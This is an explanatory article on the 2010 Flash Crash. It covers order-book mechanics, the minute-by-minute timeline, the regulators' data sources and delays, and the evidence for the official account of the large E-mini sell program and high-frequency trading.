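# The 2010 Flash Crash and the limits of complete records

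## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what does it test?

The 2010 Flash Crash was a sudden fall and recovery of US share prices on the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010 (all times here are US Eastern). Share indices were already about 4% below the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes. They regained most of that further loss in under half an hour. CNNMoney's Rooney, in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, put the market value that briefly disappeared at $1 trillion. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page listing the official documents, dates their preliminary report to 18 May and their final one to 30 September. People still dispute the agencies' explanation.

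According to most accounts, the fall began in one futures contract, the E-mini. A futures contract fixes a price today for settlement at a later date. The E-mini tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract represents $50 times the index, which was between $50,000 and $60,000 that week. When it expires, the two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares.

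### How a price falls through an order book

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the buy and sell orders waiting at each price. Here is one for a single share, with invented numbers.

| Shares waiting to buy | Price | Shares waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| | $100,000.00 | 100 |
| | $101.00 | 300 |
| | $100.50 | 250 |
| 200 | $100.00 | |
| 300 | $99.50 | |
| 100 | $99.00 | |
| 400 | $97.00 | |
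| 1,000 | $0.01 | |

Every order in the table is a limit order, which sets the worst price its owner will accept. A limit order that can't be matched at once stays in the book as a resting order. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against resting orders. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the E-mini's matching program fills the order with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the one that arrived earliest. Traders can see the quantities waiting at ten price levels on either side, but not who placed the orders.

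Suppose buyers are bidding for 200 shares at $100, and someone sends a market order to sell 100. The order fills at $100 and the price doesn't change. If the order is for 700 shares instead, 200 sell at $100, 300 at $99.50, 100 at $99 and the last 100 at $97. The seller still gets an average of about $99.21, but the latest price is now $97, and other traders' programs react to that.

If the buyers at $99.50 and $99 cancel just before the order for 700 shares arrives, the same order sells 200 shares at $100 and 400 at $97. The only buy order left is then at one cent, so the last 100 shares sell for a total of one dollar.

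The one-cent order is a stub quote. Market makers, firms that agree to quote both a buying and a selling price, used stub quotes to nominally meet that obligation when they did not want to trade. The $100,000 offer at the top of the table is a stub quote on the selling side, and a market order to buy more than 550 shares would trade against it.

The two versions of the sale differ in liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth* uses nearly the same definition and warns against judging liquidity by any single measure. The versions also leave different records. Trade data, which records only completed transactions, would show the sales at $100, $97 and one cent, but not the buyers who had just left. Message data, which records every order entered, changed, cancelled or executed, would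 also show the cancellations.

Stop-loss orders and arbitrage also mattered that day. A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell when the price falls to a level its owner has chosen. A falling price can therefore trigger new selling, which pushes the price down to the next batch of stops. Arbitrage is trading on a gap between two prices that ought to agree. If E-mini contracts drop 3% while the 500 companies' shares have not moved, a trader can buy the futures, sell the shares and keep the difference when the prices meet again. The buying supports the futures price, but the selling pushes share prices down, so a fall in Chicago spreads to New York within moments.

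### The afternoon in order

Investors were already uneasy on 6 May because they doubted that Greece could service its debts. At a press conference that began at 8:30 a.m., the European Central Bank did not address whether it might buy Greek government bonds. The yearly cost of insuring Greek debt against default rose from 8.44% to 9.38% of the insured sum in a day. Shortly after 1 p.m., the euro began to drop sharply against the dollar and the yen. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the source of these figures, describes the day up to about 2:40 p.m. as "significant, but not extraordinary".

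Meanwhile, resting buy orders in the E-mini's order book fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., according to the CFTC and SEC's final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 an automated program began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a fund manager widely identified as Waddell & Reed. This order is central to the official account.

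The steep decline began at 2:41. Over the next four minutes the E-mini fell about 3%, and so did SPY, a fund whose shares track the same index. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the E-mini lost another 1.7% and touched 1,056 points, its low for the day. By then, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Trading was still heavy, though. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade often and fast and hold small positions briefly, traded more than 27,000 contracts in those fifteen seconds, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

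At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software checks whether the latest price would trigger stop orders that, given how few orders are in the book, would move the price by more than six index points. If so, it stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction like the one that opens each trading day then sets the first new price. The safeguard had also stopped E-mini trading several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. On 6 May, trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to climb.

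The table shows how far the E-mini and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, had fallen from the previous day's close. The 2:00 and 2:40 figures come from slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared for a joint meeting that May. The others are calculated from the index levels in the preliminary report.

| Time | E-mini | Dow |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | −1.8% | −1.5% |
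| 2:40 p.m. | −4.4% | −3.9% |
| Low (2:45 to 2:47 p.m.) | −9.3% | −9.2% |
| 2:50 p.m. | −5.8% | −5.9% |
| Close | −3.6% | −3.2% |

The Dow fell as much as 995 points, to 9,872.57, and closed down 348. It lost about 570 of those 995 points in the minutes after 2:40 p.m.

Many shares were still falling after the futures had started to recover. The preliminary report lists the time, to the second, at which each of the thirty Dow shares hit its low, and all thirty lows came after trading in the E-mini had paused. Wal-Mart's was first, at 2:45:29. Procter & Gamble hit its low of $39.37, 36% below its 2:40 price, at 2:47:15, when the E-mini had been trading again for more than a minute and a half.

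Meanwhile, according to the official account, the automated systems of many firms that normally supply liquidity in shares had paused because prices had moved too far too fast. People at those firms had to decide whether to switch them back on. They worried that the data might be wrong, or that the exchanges might cancel some of the day's trades and leave the firm holding half of a hedged position. Several firms told the investigators that they feared some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms quoted worse prices, some offered smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market altogether. Market orders and triggered stop-losses kept arriving, and in some shares the only quotes left were stub quotes, so some sales went through at a cent and some purchases at prices as high as $100,000.

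That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. The CFTC and SEC counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, about 70% of which were exchange-traded funds (funds, like SPY, that trade as shares do). Only 300 of the cancelled trades took place before 2:45. But over 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the drop.

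### Record, reconstruction and explanation

The timeline above is precise to the second, and for most of history nobody could have written one like it about a panic. A nineteenth-century bank run is recorded in ledgers, letters and newspaper reports, but most of the conversations are lost. Evolution, similarly, left fossils and descendants but no register of births and deaths. A digital process can in principle be recorded in full, because each step already passes through a machine that can record it. The Flash Crash tests whether a full record is enough to explain what the whole system did.

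The answer depends on distinguishing three achievements that people conflate in ordinary speech. Having the record means the events are on file somewhere. Reconstruction means putting them into one correct sequence. Explanation means saying why the sequence went as it did, and so what would have had to be different for it to go otherwise.

The invented share shows the difference between recording a sale, reconstructing it and explaining it. If the exchange has stored every message, the record exists. To reconstruct the sale at one cent, an investigator must establish that the two cancellations came before the order to sell 700 shares. If one machine logged the cancellations and another logged the sale, a difference of a few thousandths of a second between their clocks can make the sale appear to come first. Even with a complete log and a settled sequence, people can still disagree about why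 the share traded at a cent. They can point to the person who sold 700 shares without naming a price, the buyers who withdrew, or the rule that put a one-cent quote in the book. Each was necessary for the sale to happen at that price.

The five-second pause raises the same difficulty with real data. No one disputes that the E-mini began to rise right after it. The CFTC and SEC report that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, so the pause plausibly stopped the fall. But a price that has dropped 5% in under five minutes on little news may attract buyers anyway, and we have no record of the same day without the safeguard to compare.

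Public statements at the time did not always separate these meanings. ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010) quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, who thanked the staff for "scouring the data, interviewing market participants and reconstructing the events" and said that the report "identifies what happened". "What happened" could mean the sequence of events or their cause. The order book can show that a firm's quotes disappeared at a given moment, but investigators learned from interviews that the firm feared an unknown catastrophe.

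A record of the day might also fall short because of where the trading programs came from. A selection process keeps some candidates and discards others. Natural selection is the standard example. Training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, is also a selection process in a broad sense, because it favours adjustments that improve a score. An automated market is one in a still looser sense, because firms give more money to the trading programs that earn it and rewrite or switch off the ones that lose it. No one designed the mix of programs trading the E-mini on 6 May. It resulted from earlier competition, which had mostly rewarded profit on ordinary days.

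Because that selection took months and years and the crash only minutes, a perfect log of the afternoon would show what the surviving programs did under unusual stress but almost nothing about how they had survived. One could also record the selection, at least where it happens inside computers, but that would be a much larger record than anyone had in mind in May 2010.

Regulators' records of the crash were less complete than is commonly claimed. The CME kept every message in the E-mini, but the official study of the futures market relied mainly on completed trades, and the data on share trading was spread across exchanges and brokers in different formats. This makes 6 May a less clean test of what complete records can settle. Investigators who disagree about the cause may have lacked data, in which case better records should settle the matter. But if they disagree about what would have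 happened otherwise, a fuller log of what did happen might not bring them much closer to agreement.

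## What records did the regulators have, and why did using them take months?

On 20 May 2010, two weeks after the crash, regulators and exchange executives testified before a Senate subcommittee (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). Schapiro, the SEC's chair, agreed with a senator that it was fair to say the precise sequence of events and their cause were still unknown. Later in the hearing, Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the CME's owner, CME Group, said that his company had analysed the day in detail and that its markets "functioned properly". He said it had found no trading that looked erroneous or that had contributed to the fall in shares.

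Duffy could speak so soon because a single computer system matched all E-mini orders, and his company ran it. Shares traded on 50 to 70 venues, depending on how one counted, and the SEC had no single record of those trades. But Duffy went beyond what his records could support when he called the E-mini "a leading indicator, not a cause" of falls in the share market. The CME's data could show that the E-mini turned upwards while shares in the manufacturer 3M were still falling, but not how far 3M would have fallen if the futures had held steady. CME Group also had a commercial interest in the answer.

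These are the main records that investigators could draw on.

| Record | Who held it | What it contained | Time resolution | Accounts | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini message data | The CME, which supplied it to the CFTC | Every order entered, changed, cancelled or executed | Milliseconds | Account numbers | Owners' names; trading outside the CME |
| E-mini trade file | The CFTC, from the CME | Every completed trade, with its buyer and seller | Seconds, plus a sequence number | Account numbers | Orders that never traded |
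| E-mini depth data | Anyone who bought it from the CME | Quantities waiting at ten prices on each side | Milliseconds | None | Who placed the orders; orders further from the market price |
| Share trades and best quotes | A New York Stock Exchange database | Every reported trade; the best buying and selling prices | Milliseconds | None | Orders waiting behind the best quotes |
| Share order books and audit trails | Exchanges, brokers and FINRA | Orders on each exchange, their type and the broker that sent them | No common format | Broker only | The broker's customer; orders that never reached an exchange |
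| "Blue sheets" | Each broker | The customer behind a trade | No common format | The broker's own name for the customer | An identifier shared between brokers |

### The futures records

The CME's message data comes closest to being complete. To rebuild an order book from it, an investigator starts with the orders that were waiting when trading opened and applies each message in turn. A new order joins the queue at its price, a cancellation removes an order, and a trade removes the orders it fills. This gives the full queue at every price for any moment of the day. But if a single cancellation were missing, the rebuilt book would keep an order that no longer existed in the real one.

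Andrei Kirilenko, lead author of *The Flash Crash*, worked at the CFTC in May 2010. On 24 May he told a joint CFTC-SEC advisory committee that staff could rebuild the E-mini's order book because every order went through one matching program. Staff were also looking at cancellations and who had made them, according to the meeting transcript (SEC, 2010).

However, this record covers only one market. The E-mini accounted for 78% of that day's trading in futures on broad US share indices, according to *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* (Gensler, 2010), the CFTC chairman's written evidence to the Senate. Someone who sells futures to protect a portfolio of shares looks like any other seller in the CME's data. Gensler understood the large sell order to be such a hedge, and the shares it protected do not appear in the E-mini record.

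The trade records also identified traders by account number rather than by name. The CFTC's reporting system for large traders gave the agency names at the end of each day, but to find out who was behind a particular trade on the afternoon of the crash, staff had to ask the firms that carried the accounts.

The CFTC's trade file is a narrower record. Kirilenko and colleagues, who used it for the best-known study of E-mini trading that day, say each line gives the accounts of the buyer and the seller, the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second. A sequence number shows which trades came first within each second, and an order number links trades that came from the same order. The file also records whether an order was a market or a limit order, and which side's order was already in the book.

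An analyst can use these fields to add up an account's purchases and sales and track its position through the day. The study did this to sort more than 15,000 accounts into groups, such as high-frequency traders and buyers who ended the day with many more contracts than they started with. It counted every account's position from zero each morning, so its figures are changes since the opening, not total holdings.

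The trade file records every trade, but a firm that offered to buy 500 contracts all morning and cancelled at 2:44 p.m. without trading would not appear in it, even though the price might have fallen less if the firm had left its order in place. This omission matters because the agencies attributed the crash partly to vanishing liquidity, and trade data shows who kept trading much better than it shows who stopped offering to trade.

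Outsiders could detect some order withdrawals from the depth data. If the quantity waiting at a price drops from 500 contracts to 300 and nobody trades there, orders for 200 contracts must have been withdrawn. The data doesn't show whether one trader withdrew them or twenty did, or whether the same trader was selling elsewhere in the order book.

The CFTC's staff examined completed trades and, by early July, had also rebuilt the E-mini's order book for 6 May from the CME's messages, according to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Minutes of August 11, 2010 Meeting* (2010). The result differed somewhat from what Gensler had told the Senate. He had said that there were many more resting sell orders than buy orders at 2:30, and had illustrated this with the depth at the fifth-best prices. In July, staff plotted the orders at the five best prices on each side and found that the two sides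 were generally close in number. Both fell sharply at about 2:30, with buy orders falling slightly before sell orders.

The two descriptions may be compatible, since they use different measures and both show depth declining by 2:45. But a market with far too many sellers has a different problem from one that both buyers and sellers are leaving. Even with a record of every message, someone has to decide how many price levels to count to measure depth.

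### The share records

The SEC began with far less information about share trades. Gregg Berman, a senior adviser at the agency, explained the problem to the advisory committee on 24 May by tracing a trade from the public report of the sale back to the person who had decided to make it.

Most of the SEC's work for the preliminary report used a set of databases supported by the New York Stock Exchange. One listed trades, another the best prices available nationally, and a third the best prices on each exchange. They came in different formats, and staff had to merge them. The CFTC and SEC describe the data as covering the price, time and volume of more than 19 billion traded shares, along with the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange for every millisecond of the day.

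That is an enormous amount of data, but it covers only the top of each order book. In the previous section's invented example, it would show the 200 shares that buyers wanted at $100. It would leave out the orders at $99.50, $99, $97 and one cent, which determine how far the price falls when someone sells 700 shares.

Each exchange kept its own records of those deeper orders. To use them, Berman said, his staff would have to "pretend to be an exchange for the day", feeding in all the orders and working out the order book as the exchange's computers had done, then repeat this for the other exchanges. As of 24 May they had started but had not yet analysed the depth of the books, including how many orders traders had placed and withdrawn.

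Some orders never reached an exchange, because brokers often pass small investors' orders to internalisers, firms that fill them from their own holdings. The SEC had no order books for these firms. Robert Cook, who ran the SEC division responsible for trading, told the committee of some emerging evidence that large internalisers had stopped filling orders during the crash. If they did, the SEC lacked some of the order records for one of the more important changes that afternoon.

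Staff needed the audit trails to learn what kind of order had produced a trade. Every exchange had its own rules for their contents, item names and file layout. Schapiro told the senators that NYSE Arca, BATS and ISE kept only basic books and records, not full audit information. Richard Ketchum, the head of FINRA, said the existing trail identified the brokers that executed and cleared a trade but not everyone whose trading significantly affected prices.

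To identify customers, regulators had to ask each broker for its blue sheets. Each broker used its own names for customers, so one hedge fund could appear under five names at five brokers. An investigator who missed the connection would mistake one large seller for five smaller ones. Some traders used a broker's connection to send orders straight to an exchange, and Berman warned that the blue sheets might not show exactly what those traders had ordered or when.

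The stock market records from 2010 were nearly complete for trades and best quotes, but not for orders. Some venues did not keep a full audit trail for the SEC to request.

At the same meeting, Maureen O'Hara, a Cornell University finance professor and committee member, pointed to another gap. Exchanges sold their own fast data feeds to some firms, while other firms relied on a combined public feed. She asked how much the feeds had differed during the crash, and whether some traders had received worse information than others. The staff didn't yet know. Even a complete record of the orders an exchange received may not include the prices a trader's program had received when it sent an order.

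### Where the months went

The agencies announced the joint advisory committee on 10 May, four days after the crash, and made the crash its first task, according to ThinkAdvisor's *The Regulators Never Sleep* (2010). By then, FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm were already asking brokers for explanations. They interviewed about 20 of the most active firms to find out whether someone had typed in the wrong number, and none reported such an error.

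The preliminary report came out on 18 May, twelve days after the crash. It already described an unnamed trader who had used the E-mini as a hedge and had sold without buying from about 2:32 to 2:51. The regulators were much less certain about the cause of the crash. For the share market, they thought it was too early for firm conclusions "or even many tentative ones", and they warned that further data might substantially alter their findings.

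They also explained why the work was slow. Reconstructing even a few hours of trading involved "thousands of products, millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points". Trading took place in microseconds, but the process of creating, formatting and collecting the data was "neither standardized nor fully automated". Six days later, discussing data that included the order books, Berman spoke of tens of billions of separate data elements.

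Regulators spent much of the time requesting records. The CFTC sent special calls, which are orders to hand over information, to more than 40 large futures traders. It sent others to dealers in swaps, private contracts through which investors can also bet on share indices. By 18 May it had received over 25 gigabytes of data in more than 307,000 files. The files averaged only about 80 kilobytes, so their number may have been as much of a burden as their total size. For share trading, the SEC depended on exchanges and FINRA to collect some of the records before its staff could compile them.

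The SEC's computers were another obstacle. Schapiro told the senators that the agency's technology had fallen behind and that the terabytes of incoming data sometimes slowed its systems to a halt. Nearly 100 people were working on the inquiry, and she was considering hiring an outside firm to help with the calculations. Ketchum, who had tried to piece together similar data in the autumn of 2008, advised Berman to begin with very short, critical moments instead of the whole afternoon.

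Staff then had to check and align the data. The exchange database marked some trades as having the wrong time. Nobody knew the correct times, so the preliminary report left those trades out of its count. Even timestamps that looked valid did not always show the order of events. Berman told the committee that an event stamped 3.567 had not necessarily happened before one stamped 3.568. Orders took time to travel between venues, and the venues' clocks differed.

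To limit the problem, Berman's staff grouped events by the second. The preliminary report counted 7.1 million share trades in the twenty minutes after 2:40 p.m., an average of nearly 6,000 a second. Grouping them hides the order of events within each second and can produce false patterns. Some of the SEC's charts seemed to show trades at worse prices than another exchange was offering at the time. Berman thought that some of these might appear only because the quotes and trades had fallen on opposite sides of a one-second boundary.

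The E-mini trade file also gives times only to the second, but its sequence numbers put the trades in order. No similar numbering linked trades in Chicago with those in New York, or trades on one share exchange with those on another. For some questions this makes little difference. Gensler told the Senate that the fund SPY began to recover seven seconds after the E-mini did, and a small clock error would not reverse that order. But a program that trades on price gaps between markets can react in milliseconds, so determining which market moved first at that speed requires clocks that agree at least that closely.

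Over the summer the inquiry relied on interviews as well as files. On 22 June the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee heard from exchanges and traders (*Minutes of June 22, 2010 Meeting*, 2010). By 7 July SEC staff had learned from interviews how widely market makers had withdrawn. Some firms had switched to trading by hand, but they could follow only a few securities and could not keep up. The interviews also helped staff trace many of the trades at stub quotes.

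Scattered data seems to have caused only part of the delay, since work on the futures data also took months. Gensler said the CFTC received its futures data the day after the crash and could examine it down to the order book if necessary. But its staff did not present a rebuilt book to members of the committee until 6 July, two months later, and on 11 August they were still analysing how different groups of traders had behaved.

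Using the records took months partly because staff could not tell what was unusual about 6 May from that day's records alone. At the May meeting, Robert Engle, an economist at New York University, asked whether the drop in liquidity was extraordinary or normal when prices become volatile. Kirilenko replied that staff would need to look at other days. In August, according to the minutes, staff had only recently obtained order-book data for such a comparison.

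The final report followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, and staff presented it to the committee on 5 November. About twenty months after the crash, Schapiro told Reuters it was unacceptable that the regulator of such large markets "cannot easily reconstruct trading". The Fiscal Times, which carried the interview, reported that having to seek data from the exchanges delayed the report by nearly five months. A delay that long would fill almost the entire period between the crash and the report, leaving almost no time for analysis. The futures data arrived much sooner, but the joint report had to wait for both agencies to finish.

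### Who could check the work

Anyone willing to pay could analyse the CME's depth data, but access to the account-level data was restricted. US law generally forbids the CFTC from revealing information about individual traders, and the preliminary report cites that law in a note to its description of the large sell order. The law protects firms whose rivals could otherwise study their positions and methods, but it also prevents outsiders from freely repeating the CFTC's calculations.

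Some academics got access to the records by working for the CFTC. Kirilenko had been a full-time employee, Albert Kyle and Tugkan Tuzun had been contractors, and Mehrdad Samadi had been both. Their paper groups accounts and omits individual accounts' trading volumes and positions. Before its release, the CFTC reviewed how they had combined the data, how they presented the results and what they would make public.

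Readers can therefore check the paper's formulas but can't test how different cutoffs would affect its results. For example, to count as an intermediary, an account had to have an end-of-day position that averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume over the three days before the crash, and it had to meet other tests. The authors say that their cutoffs suit this sample and may need adjusting for other markets. Testing a limit of 3% or 10% would require the account data.

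Kirilenko and colleagues say that the agencies' final report based its account of the E-mini partly on the preliminary analysis in the original version of their paper. The paper and the report are therefore not fully independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than the same result from two separate investigations.

Kirilenko and colleagues report that Clark-Joseph applied their classification to message data in 2014 and confirmed that the accounts they called high-frequency traders sent messages within milliseconds. Hayes and colleagues supported the classification in 2012 with simulated trading designed to resemble the E-mini market. These checks make it more likely that the groups reflect real differences between traders, but they do not test the official explanation of why the price fell.

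Restricted access makes even simple factual disputes hard for outsiders to settle. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the large seller never submitted an order that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied that seller's trading, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately. The CFTC's trade file records the type of order behind every trade, so anyone with permission to open it could count the seller's market orders.

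## What did the official report blame, and does the evidence support it?

The final report traced the crash to a large automated sale of E-mini contracts in a market that was already running short of buyers. Staff of the CFTC and SEC wrote it, and, according to its title page, the commissions themselves "expressed no view" on the findings.

Journalists tended to simplify the report's account. MarketWatch printed an edited text of the report's summary under the headline *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which made a stronger claim than the summary did. FOW's headline, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, was just as blunt. But the day after the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

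The summary falls between these readings. Staff wrote that when a market is already under stress, a program selling a large quantity can set off "extreme price movements", particularly if it ignores prices, and that such a program and other traders' programs can together remove liquidity from a market very quickly. To test the report, we therefore need to check whether the sale started the fall and whether the reactions staff described made it so deep.

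### The order

The report does not name the seller. Fortune (2010) carried a statement from Waddell & Reed, which managed $74 billion, 86% of it in share funds. The firm said that on 6 May, "as on many trading days", it had traded index futures as part of the normal running of its funds. Managers often sell E-minis to protect such funds. If share prices fall, the profit on the futures offsets some of the loss without the manager having to sell the shares.

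Someone with 75,000 contracts to sell can ask an intermediary to arrange the trade, enter orders by hand, or use a program. This seller used a program that was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. If 40,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 3,600 in the next. It was not set to adjust for price or to spread the sale over the day.

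Traders use volume targets to keep a large sale from overwhelming the market. Heavy trading usually means there are many buyers, so a program can sell more without moving the price much. That reasoning fails if much of the trading is firms passing the same contracts to one another, which staff believed had happened on 6 May.

The same firm had made a sale at least as large in a single day during the previous twelve months. It combined manual orders with several programs that used price, time and volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the same number in about twenty minutes.

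This comparison is the closest the investigators had to a control, but the market differed as well as the method. The $2.65 billion of buy orders left in the E-mini's book at 2:30 p.m. covered roughly 48,000 contracts, and the program was about to sell one and a half times that number. New buy orders arrive constantly, so the sale was possible, but only if they kept arriving. A CFTC staff member told MarketWatch that it was an "unfortunate" time to place the trade.

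### How the fall spread, according to the agencies

Three groups bought contracts from the program and other sellers: high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to hold the contracts for longer, and arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis while selling SPY or the individual shares in the index. Staff thought the intermediaries were the likely buyers of the program's first orders.

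High-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these aggressively, meaning they traded against buy orders already in the book. They were reselling contracts they had bought a few minutes earlier, while the program was still selling.

During the same minutes, high-frequency traders bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of all trading. The program sold faster in response to the higher volume, although longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The combined selling drove the E-mini down about 3% in four minutes.

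Traders then began reselling contracts almost as soon as they bought them, which staff called a "hot-potato" effect. If a trader buys a contract, dislikes the risk and resells it two seconds later to another trader who does the same, ten such sales add ten trades to the volume figures without finding anyone willing to keep the contract. In the last fifteen seconds of the fall, high-frequency traders were dealing mostly with one another and accounted for about 49% of trading. By then the order book held only about $58 million in buy orders.

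Some common measures of liquidity barely showed this. CME Group said in a speech about the day that for most of that hour, the gap between the best buying and selling prices in the E-mini was one tick, the minimum price step, worth $12.50 a contract. A trader could have sold one contract at little cost, but selling 2,000 at 2:45:28 would have used up every buy order in the book.

The second liquidity crisis, in individual shares, began at about 2:45, as firms' trading systems paused automatically. The report confirmed early signs that internalisers had stopped filling small investors' orders. Many internalisers sent most or all of these orders to the exchanges, where other buyers were leaving. Share volume had risen nearly tenfold, too much for firms trading by hand to follow. High-frequency traders in shares were net sellers during the broad decline, and some of them later stopped trading.

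The sell order explains less about this second crisis. Staff could trace the fall from the E-mini to SPY through the arbitrageurs' trades and what those firms told them. But the sales of shares for a cent happened after the E-mini had started to rise, and they depended on other conditions, such as the stub quotes and each firm's own rule for when to stop trading. The SEC acted on these conditions before it had a final explanation. On 10 June it approved a trial rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five.

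### A worked example of the feedback

Numbers make it easier to judge the claim that the program sold faster because its own sales had raised the volume. Only the 9% in this illustration comes from the report.

Suppose that other people trade 30,000 contracts a minute for reasons unconnected with the program. Each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades within the minute, counting the sale itself. If the buyer keeps the contract, *m* is 1. If it changes hands four more times, *m* is 5. Then:

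- the program's sales this minute = 0.09 × all trades last minute
- all trades in a minute = 30,000 + *m* × the program's sales in that minute

If sales settle at a level S, then S = 0.09 × (30,000 + *m*S), so S = 2,700 ÷ (1 − 0.09*m*). The table shows the program's sales from its first minute.

| Minute | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 2,943 | 3,915 | 5,616 |
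| 3 | 2,965 | 4,462 | 8,765 |
| 4 | 2,967 | 4,708 | 12,167 |
| 5 | 2,967 | 4,819 | 15,840 |
| Eventually | about 2,970 | about 4,910 | no limit |

When *m* is 1, the program's own sales barely affect its speed. When *m* is 5, it ends up selling about 65% faster than it does at 1. Once *m* passes about 11 (1 divided by 0.09), each contract sold adds enough volume to trigger more than one further sale, and selling accelerates until the order runs out. At *m* = 12, the program would finish selling all 75,000 contracts in its seventh minute.

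The real program took nearly three times as long. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of roughly 2,700 a minute. So runaway feedback did not last for the whole fall, though it might have operated for a minute or two near the end.

The trade file isn't enough to determine *m*. It can show that a high-frequency trader bought a contract from the program and sold it four seconds later, but that trader might have made a similar trade without the program. If outside volume had tripled because of the news from Greece, the program's sales would have roughly tripled too, with *m* still at 1. The illustration also leaves out prices. Sales of 4,910 contracts a minute need not move the price if enough people want to buy them.

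### What the trading accounts show

Kirilenko and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on who did what in the E-mini. They divided the accounts into six groups, including one they called "market makers". The traders in this group had no duty to quote prices, unlike the share-market firms that used stub quotes.

| Group | How an account qualified | Behaviour as the E-mini fell |
|---|---|---|
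| High-frequency traders | Passed the tests for an intermediary on 3 to 5 May and was among the 16 that traded most often | Bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause |
| Market makers | Passed the same tests but traded less often | Bought, and kept the contracts until after the pause |
| Fundamental sellers | Traded at least 10 contracts and ended the day with net sales of at least 15% of its own volume | Sold far more than fundamental buyers bought |
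| Fundamental buyers | The same, with net purchases | Bought too little to match the sellers |
| Opportunistic traders | Traded at least 10 contracts and fitted none of the groups above | Took up most of the difference |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts | Made up less than 1% of trading across the four days studied |

The intermediary tests were meant to pick out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position. An account had to end the day with a small position and stay close to that position from minute to minute. Its typical distance from the end-of-day position, averaged over the three days, could not exceed 0.5% of its daily volume. The 16 qualifying accounts with the most trades were classed as high-frequency traders. The cutoff of 16 is a judgement, but there was a large gap in trading volume between the sixteenth and seventeenth accounts,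 and ranking by volume instead gave similar results.

The study fixed the membership of both intermediary groups before looking at 6 May, so an account's trading during the crash could not affect whether it was included. The fundamental and opportunistic groups are less reliable because the study reclassified those accounts each day. A trader who had meant to resell quickly on 6 May but ended the day still holding the contracts might count as a fundamental buyer.

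The theory behind the paper concerns how much risk intermediaries will carry. In a model by Huang and Wang, being constantly ready to trade costs money, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden burst of selling. When the burst comes, they buy until they reach their limit, then buy more only at a much lower price. Prices can therefore crash without any bad news about the asset's value.

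Traders' holdings fit this account. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts net on any of the four days, and market makers never held more than 1,500. From 2:32 until the pause, fundamental sellers' net sales exceeded fundamental buyers' net purchases by 33,944 contracts, around six times the two groups' combined maximum. Opportunistic traders took most of the remainder. The authors think they could do this because many were selling shares at the same time and so weren't exposed to the fall.

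#### Did high-frequency traders change their behaviour?

To find out, the authors compared the group's holdings with prices second by second. Their baseline equation, slightly simplified, is:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + β₀Δp(t) + β₁Δp(t−1) + … + β₂₀Δp(t−20) + ε(t)

y(t) is the number of contracts the group holds at second t, Δy is the change in that number from the previous second, and Δp is the change in price, measured in ticks. The δ term measures the group's tendency to return to a target holding. The β terms measure how its buying and selling vary with price changes in the same second and in each of the previous twenty, and ε is the part the other terms don't explain.

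From 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. Market makers did the opposite. A second version of the equation added terms that let each relationship differ during the crash and the recovery. For high-frequency traders while the price fell, only one added term, for the price change four seconds earlier, differed clearly from zero, and a joint test gave little evidence that their pattern had changed. Market makers' pattern changed by more than chance could easily explain.

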